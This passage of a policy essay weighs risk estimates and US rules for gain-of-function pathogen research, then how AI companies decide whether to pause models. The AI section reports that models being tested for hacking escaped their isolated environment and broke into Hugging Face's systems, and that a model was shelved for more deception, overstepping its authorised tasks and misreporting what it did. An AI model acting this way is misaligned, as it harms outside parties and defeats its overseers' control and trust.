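| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | No data support the number |
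| Vaccinating staff | 3 times | Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines, so this partly counts them twice |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The same, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated and vaccinated workers shed less virus | 100 times | 5 to 8 times is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 times | No data support the number, and someone has to notice the infection |
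| The virus spreads less easily than pandemic flu | 2 times | Researchers justified the experiments by their relevance to people |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* adds a statistical point about the first step. If nobody has seen an event in a given number of years, the usual upper limit for its rate is three divided by that number, but Fouchier had used one divided by that number.

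His two largest reductions, which together lower the estimate by a factor of 10,000, depend heavily on someone noticing the infection in time. If the laboratory missed one infection in ten, and drugs and quarantine came too late to help in those cases, that alone would raise his estimate by a factor of about 1,000, to once in 33 million years. The risk would still be far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

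Accidents in which staff unknowingly send dangerous material out of the laboratory are a bigger problem for Fouchier's argument. In three incidents that became public in 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent such material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff in one building do not protect people in the building that receives the sample. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) found that human error caused a high percentage of incidents, and noted that Fouchier's description of his safeguards mostly covered mechanical systems.

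Ord and colleagues' warning about tiny probabilities applies to Fouchier's figure. If there is a 1% chance that he is wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is right, the risk is about one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times his upper estimate.

Pooling the two estimates would not help a board much, because the result depends on the method. With equal weights, the linear pool of 0.1% and 3 in 100 billion is 0.05%, and the logarithmic pool is about one in six million. The first is about 3,000 times the second, so a board would do better to examine the seven steps.

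The estimates also cover different laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average for American laboratories, which suits a government writing one rule for everyone. Fouchier's estimate was for a single, unusually well-protected laboratory, so it is better suited to an inspector deciding whether to license that laboratory. He concluded that the research should restart only in laboratories with comparable protection. A regulator could accept that condition even if it rejected his arithmetic, provided it could check that the protection worked.

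In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz calculated the risk for the whole field instead of one laboratory. If *P* is the chance of an escaped infection per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one escape from *n* laboratories over *y* years is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*yn*). For 30 laboratories over ten years, this is 45% if *P* is 0.2%, and 0.03% if *P* is Fouchier's one in a million. Klotz then assumed that each escape had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's rate, the expected toll was 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year, and Klotz doubted that any ethics committee would approve a study expected to cause that many deaths.

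Klotz accepted only half of Fouchier's case in that calculation. If Klotz had also used Fouchier's estimate of how rarely an infected worker would pass on the virus, the expected toll would have been about one death across all 30 laboratories in ten years. Fouchier (2015) replied that inspectors from two countries had audited his facility, and that many of the objections apply equally to research on natural germs.

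He also argued that nature is a far more likely source of the next pandemic, since flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. That is about a 3.3% chance each year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, 30 laboratories would add between 0.3% and 3% a year, so at the upper end they would be nearly as likely as nature to start a pandemic.

### What the experiments were worth

Even a low risk can be too high if the research achieves nothing. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that these experiments should be compared with what else the same money could fund, such as safer flu research, vaccines or better surveillance. Any experiment may lead to unexpected discoveries, so that possibility is no reason to prefer the dangerous ones.

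Defenders could cite CDC scientists, who wrote that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified, and had used such mutations to judge the threat from another bird flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether this improved any decision, because nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. One mutation that earlier studies had linked to more dangerous flu appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but didn't make it deadlier or more contagious.

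The benefit and the danger of the experiments both depend partly on how well results in ferrets apply to people, which is uncertain. If ferrets are a good guide, the experiments may give useful warnings, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic. If they are a poor guide, the warnings are less useful and an escape is less dangerous. An adviser who assumes that ferrets resemble people when discussing benefits, and that they don't when discussing risks, is overstating the case for going ahead. A board can catch this by asking for a single probability that the results apply to people and using it to estimate both the benefits and the risks.

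### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014, the American government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It exempted the study and testing of natural strains, unless the tests were likely to have those effects. It also asked researchers who already had money for such experiments, from any source, to stop them voluntarily. The NIH identified 18 of its own projects that might meet the definition.

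The order was fairly narrow in scope, and it assigned NSABB and the National Academy of Sciences to lead a review and recommend how to assess such experiments. However, it set no end date. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, so a slow review would prolong it, and researchers who wanted to resume could do little to end it sooner. It lasted more than three years, until December 2017.

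Some scientists also found the pause's boundaries unclear. Although Imperiale, the NSABB member, had criticised Fouchier's changing account of the virus, he and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall wrote in November 2014 to object to the pause's "vagueness and costs", according to NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022).

The NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. NSABB planned to discuss the final report in January 2016, according to NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments* (2016). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises the assessment as finding a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US gain-of-function research would cause a global pandemic, and that deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents.

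Gryphon's estimate covers a whole country, so the other estimates have to be scaled up for comparison. Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the NIH's pause. For 15 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a 0.15% to 1.5% chance a year, and Fouchier's imply about one in two billion at most. Gryphon's range is between 15 and 75 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and at least 40,000 times higher than Fouchier's. The comparison is rough, because not all 15 laboratories were American and some studied other viruses. Still, Gryphon, which neither side had chosen, produced an estimate much closer to the critics' than to Fouchier's.

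The assessment did not settle whether to resume the research. It estimated that an escaped natural flu strain would kill 4 million to 80 million people. If an engineered strain did similar harm, accidents in American laboratories would kill 80 to 80,000 people a year on average. If the research improved vaccines, it might plausibly save 80 lives a year, but 80,000 is much harder to believe.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* raises Gryphon's estimate eightfold through further assumptions. It doubles the range to include misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that only a quarter of the work takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year that such research worldwide causes a pandemic, or about one pandemic every 125 years at the upper end.

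In the commissioned ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, the philosopher Michael Selgelid presented the rival estimates of escape risk side by side and noted that misuse is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what malicious people decide to do. He proposed judging each study on several principles, including whether its benefits are proportionate to its risks and whether those risks are fairly distributed. He treated acceptability as a matter of degree. This approach helps a committee explain its reasons, but two members can apply the same principles and still disagree about how much risk is too much.

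In May 2016, NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight, mainly work likely to produce a germ that was both highly contagious and highly virulent. It wanted experts to review such proposals before anyone funded them, and accepted that some experiments should never go ahead. The government turned this advice into a review framework in 2017. The NIH and other agencies of the health department would refer the most worrying proposals to a departmental panel, which could recommend funding them, funding them with conditions, or refusing them. The NIH then lifted the pause.

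### What the pause taught, and whom it persuaded

The review produced a narrower category of dangerous work and a standing procedure for handling it. There is little sign that it changed the minds of the people who had argued most. Early in 2015, Fouchier was calling for the experiments to restart, while Klotz wanted an indefinite pause. Lipsitch was still asking for stricter rules in 2022.

The pause could have produced more evidence, because the most useful missing facts could have been gathered without making a dangerous virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby had to use the wrong number of laboratory-years because the right one was not public, though the government could have collected it from the laboratories it already regulated. Lipsitch and Inglesby also noted that many secure laboratories do not routinely test workers' blood for signs of past infection. Regular tests of people working with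 ordinary flu viruses would have shown how many infections go unnoticed, and Fouchier's two largest reductions depend mainly on that number.

Recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s could test some hazards only by doing restricted experiments, but flu researchers in 2014 did not have that problem. A board that orders a pause should therefore list the numbers that the opposing estimates depend on, and first fund the measurements that don't require the paused work.

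Such data would not have answered every objection. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported to the CDC between 2004 and 2010 spread to another person. This is reassuring about ordinary laboratory work, but a virus designed to spread through the air could behave very differently from the germs behind those infections.

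### From the 2017 framework to the 2024 policy

Critics of the 2017 framework objected to its secrecy and gaps. In 2022 Boston University carried out a disputed coronavirus experiment without the federal review, and university officials said the government had not funded the work. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports calls for the government to explain how it decided which studies could proceed.

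NSABB had begun another review in January 2020 but suspended it so that members could work on COVID-19. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) describe how the pandemic strengthened the case for wider rules. The coronavirus killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected but still did enormous damage, so a rule covering only highly lethal germs could miss equally harmful ones.

The White House issued a new policy on risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change partly to concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan, China, that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The policy brought more experiments under special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have done. Officials replaced the term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because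 the older term was vague. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than its predecessor but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered agencies, by executive order, to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The NIH began carrying out the order within days. In June it issued a further notice on ending or suspending projects.

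Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts thought its wording was so broad that it could stop research with low risks and large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If so, the critics' worry was justified, because an escaped tuberculosis strain is much less likely to cause a sudden pandemic than an engineered flu virus.

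The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for any study that meets two conditions. First, the study seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful, more contagious or resistant to treatment, or re-creating an extinct one. Second, it could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or the loss of trade in an important crop.

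| Measure | Work covered | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 voluntary pause | Making H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | Researchers stop by agreement |
| 2014 funding pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | Creating or using enhanced pandemic germs | A departmental panel reviews it before funding |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of germs and experiments | Institutions and agencies review it, with most scrutiny for enhanced pandemic germs |
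| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the study meets both conditions | No federal money |

A study that only might meet the definition can still get funding after review. The researcher first declares in writing whether the proposal might meet the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the researcher's institution helps prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to keep the work within the rules. A new review body, separate from the institution, then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and cover fields from microbiology and ethics to law enforcement. The body must publish an annual report, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a study is safe.

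These provisions respond to some earlier complaints. Osterholm had objected to relying on experts with a stake in the outcome, and Lipsitch had objected to secrecy. But the body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the agencies make the final decision. Scientists whose proposals are rejected have no stated right of appeal.

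### The arguments over the ban

Supporters argue that a firm prohibition is easier to understand and enforce than a series of overlapping reviews. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents the policy as a single clear standard that will restore public trust. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on such work. MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* reports that he also argued that the great majority of biomedical research is beneficial and that only work with extraordinary risks should face the most scrutiny.

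A ban also makes sense in decision theory if the range of possible harm is wide enough. A reviewer who studies one proposal at a time may approve each because its risk is small, even though the combined risk across dozens of laboratories is unacceptable. Klotz's calculation for 30 laboratories shows how this can happen.

Critics reply that banning the work has risks too. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar warnings from infectious disease experts.

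To test their claims, critics of the ban could name past treatments or vaccines that it would have prevented, and supporters could show that scientists would have developed them in other ways. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but researchers often cannot know which early experiments will lead to one.

The policy's vagueness worries people on both sides. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

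The policy's wording supports Lipsitch's point. It bans dangerous studies outright, but a footnote requires officials to weigh the possible benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. A strict official could therefore refuse a study that a lenient one would approve. The policy also applies to outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood" but gives no number, so one reviewer might take that to mean 1% and another 10%. The new body has to write its own criteria, and it could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a dozen hypothetical proposals with its decision on each.

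The penalties may discourage harmless work even if nobody intends them to. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless study loses some months to a review. Cautious scientists will therefore report too much or choose a different subject. Supporters may welcome that caution, but excessive reporting could also make the few dangerous proposals harder to find among many safe ones. A ruling within a week or two on whether a study needs review would reduce this problem.

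The ban covers only federal money. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous work funded by others, but stopping private research would require a new law. The policy also urges other countries to end dangerous research but cannot compel them, so the work could continue abroad. Fouchier's laboratory, for example, had money from the European Union as well as the NIH.

The suspension that began in May 2025 continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. The deadlines are 18 October 2026 for the body and mid-November for the guidance to institutions. The policy has no provision for the suspended projects if agencies miss those dates, so a harmless study could stay suspended because of an administrative delay.

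## How AI developers decide whether to slow down

The American ban on dangerous biological research covers only federally funded work. Companies pay for most of the research behind the most capable AI models, so their own executives and directors largely decide how fast it goes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a body with formal authority to hold back a model, but it is much harder to find out whether any of these bodies has ever overruled the executives.

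### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, senior executives accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

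In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee and the full board the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The committee now sits under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and covers safety practices across the whole organisation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release (Fortune, 2025).

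OpenAI has slowed down at least twice, though it is unclear what part the committee played. In summer 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this only a week later, and then stopped training new models for two weeks to improve its safeguards. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

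The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so a committee that could only block releases would have been too late to prevent it. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

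Anthropic leaves most decisions about whether to slow down to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, staff write a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the report is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose special shares let it elect and remove some directors and, under its original design, eventually a majority.

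The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the danger other companies' systems already pose. The exception makes sense, because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument easy to accept. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, so an officer who wanted to keep a decision from the board might be able to rule that the exception did not apply.

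Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust more influence in April 2026 by letting it request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. However, the company can wait up to a week after sending a report to the board and the Trust before sending it to outside reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment. They may therefore be criticising a decision the executives have already made.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model. Its AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from future systems that could match people at most mental tasks. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to bodies such as these for approval. There is no well-known case of either council stopping a leading model, but both meet in private, so it could have happened without outsiders knowing.

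### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, and it mostly concerns how directors reach a decision. Langenbucher (2024) explains in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that a court will uphold a business decision if the directors acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest and took the care that a reasonably prudent person would. They must inform themselves, but they need not collect every available fact. They may rely in good faith on staff and outside experts. An outside expert must have been chosen with reasonable care, and the directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's expertise.

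A board that heard opposite advice about a pause from two well-qualified experts would therefore probably be safe from liability whichever one it followed. German courts are more demanding and expect directors to use their own knowledge to check whether an expert's advice is plausible. Langenbucher doubts that directors can question an opaque AI system the way they can question a person. This could become important because Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that they might be able to manipulate the evidence.

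Directors must also make a good-faith effort to watch for serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Shareholders usually lose such cases because they have to show that directors acted in bad faith, for instance by knowingly ignoring warning signs. Courts have mostly applied this duty to illegal conduct and have been reluctant to punish directors for taking lawful business risks, so it is unclear whether directors would be liable for releasing a dangerous model that broke no law. New safety laws could make liability more likely, because a board that ignored a legal duty to report incidents would be tolerating illegal conduct.

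OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public-benefit corporations. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty makes an expensive pause easier to defend but does not require one. People harmed by a model can't sue to enforce the duty. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, 2% or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less.

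Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could cite this purpose to argue for pausing or for staying ahead of careless rivals. OpenAI has a stricter rule, agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, that its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. This removes one bad reason for going ahead, but directors who care only about the mission can still disagree about whether a pause would serve it.

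### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

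According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion differs from the common description of the events as a fight about safety. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed him, gave a different account in a podcast interview that year. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected him to undermine it.

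OpenAI has not published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders cannot tell how consistent these accounts are. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, and that most of its evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati. If the other directors relied mainly on that memo, the four votes were much weaker evidence than four independent judgements would have been.

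The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. A board that might one day have to stop a popular project should expect the same pressure from staff and investors. It needs reasons it can publish the day it acts and someone ready to run the company by the next day.

### Anthropic's change of policy

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of the policy (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), it argued that if it paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation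 had not yet arisen.

Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outsiders do not know how the directors voted or whether the Trust objected. The new policy still includes some commitments to delay, but most depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What version 3.0 commits Anthropic to do |
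|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as long as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures | Delay as long as needed to match them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
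| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The situation in the last row is probably the most likely one in a close race, and one careless competitor is enough to cause it. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This is less useful to a rival than a commitment would be, because a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Anthropic will do.

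Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety commitments. In the company's defence, it had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar promises. Announcing the change in advance was also more honest than breaking the promise in the middle of a crisis. But a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it looks likely to hurt the business was never much of a restraint.

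### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it kept to its authorised tasks and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

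This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about the procedure, because the public does not know how far the model fell short, whether OpenAI fixed the passing score before seeing the results, or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

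Requiring a new model to do at least as well as the old one on safety tests is a simple rule, and a failed test is hard to dispute. But a more dangerous model can still pass. If a new model misleads users as often as the last one but can do much more on its own, each deception could cause more damage.

### What rivals would do

People can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to stop developing it. Anthropic argues for continuing because the world would be less safe if careful developers dropped out. One of its executives told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

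In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged staff who care about safety to quit. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and the board reversed its firing of Sam Altman within days, which suggests that staff do have power over a company's decisions. But if only the most cautious people leave, those who remain will be less cautious, and the company may hire replacements. Bengio's advice would make AI safer only if enough people followed it to slow the companies down.

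In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to their newsletter, *AISN #86*. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for a pause.

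An example shows how much can depend on rivals. Suppose two advisers agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if their company continues. They also agree that it would be 12% if the company stopped and its rivals carried on with weaker safeguards, and 5% if the company stopped and its rivals slowed down too. If *x* is the chance that the rivals would follow, the risk after stopping is

12% − 7% × *x*.

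Stopping makes the world safer only if *x* is above about 29%. An adviser who puts *x* at 10% expects stopping to raise the risk to 11.3%, and one who puts it at 60% expects stopping to lower it to 7.8%. They would give the board opposite advice, and more research on the company's own model would not help them agree.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. So a company can pause briefly on its own, but its main rival may not follow. This is only one case, and OpenAI was responding partly to a break-in by its own models, which gave Anthropic less reason to stop.

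By the autumn OpenAI was also asking for common rules. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards. Taken literally, this would set the decision threshold at zero, and no company could ever release a powerful model. OpenAI later proposed requiring all leading developers to prove their safeguards at a series of agreed capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact limit for the first check or how a company would pass it. The companies are most likely to disagree about these details.

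### Thresholds set in advance

Developers can settle part of a dispute by setting a threshold before anyone knows which project it will affect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, finds that companies' policies include commitments to stop development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the right safeguards.

Astra is the best example so far of a threshold that changed what a company did. OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, rather than waiting for proof that it was. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and required stronger safeguards before release. Nobody had to persuade the executives that hacking was a serious danger, because the company had written that down more than a year earlier.

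Once a developer sets a threshold, the argument often becomes whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A threshold's wording can also be ambiguous. The next version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that could fit two years of progress into one, and some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic has since explained that it means doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and better algorithms normally make AI training 9 times more effective in a year, reaching the threshold would mean making it 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain.

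A company can also rewrite its thresholds when a model is about to reach them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework as Astra was approaching the Critical threshold. The revision may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI has introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs. But directors who already know which model a rule will affect can choose the rule to suit the model. Anthropic can wait until the day its policy changes take effect to publish them, so the public may have no time to object to a weaker rule. A board could require 90 days' notice before any rule is weakened and let stricter rules take effect at once.

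### Outside audits and ethics boards

State laws are beginning to back these policies with legal requirements. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to that law and to the European Union's rules. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

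Audits can settle disputes about whether a company kept its promises, such as whether it ran the tests it had listed. They are less useful if the promises are weak. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but under version 3.0 that review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good. An Illinois auditor who could judge only compliance would have the same limitation, and a company could pass more easily by promising less. California's law makes it slightly harder for a developer to weaken its promises, because a developer that changes its framework has to publish a justification within 30 days.

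Some governance researchers also want AI companies to set up ethics boards, which could advise the directors, review releases or have a binding veto. The record of advisory boards is not encouraging. In 2019 Google closed an outside AI council about a week after announcing it, because of protests over two of its members. In 2022 nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced a plan for armed drones in schools. Axon suspended the plan within days amid public criticism. The members' public opposition may have had some effect, but they could use resignation as pressure only once.

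A separate organisation with a contract would be in a stronger position. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, has its own legal structure and makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. An AI company could give an outside board the right to delay a release for 60 days, access to the test results, and money to hire its own experts. To prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, the right to delay would also have to cover internal testing. The outside board would still face the same disagreement about rivals as the company's directors, and it might know less about those rivals' plans.
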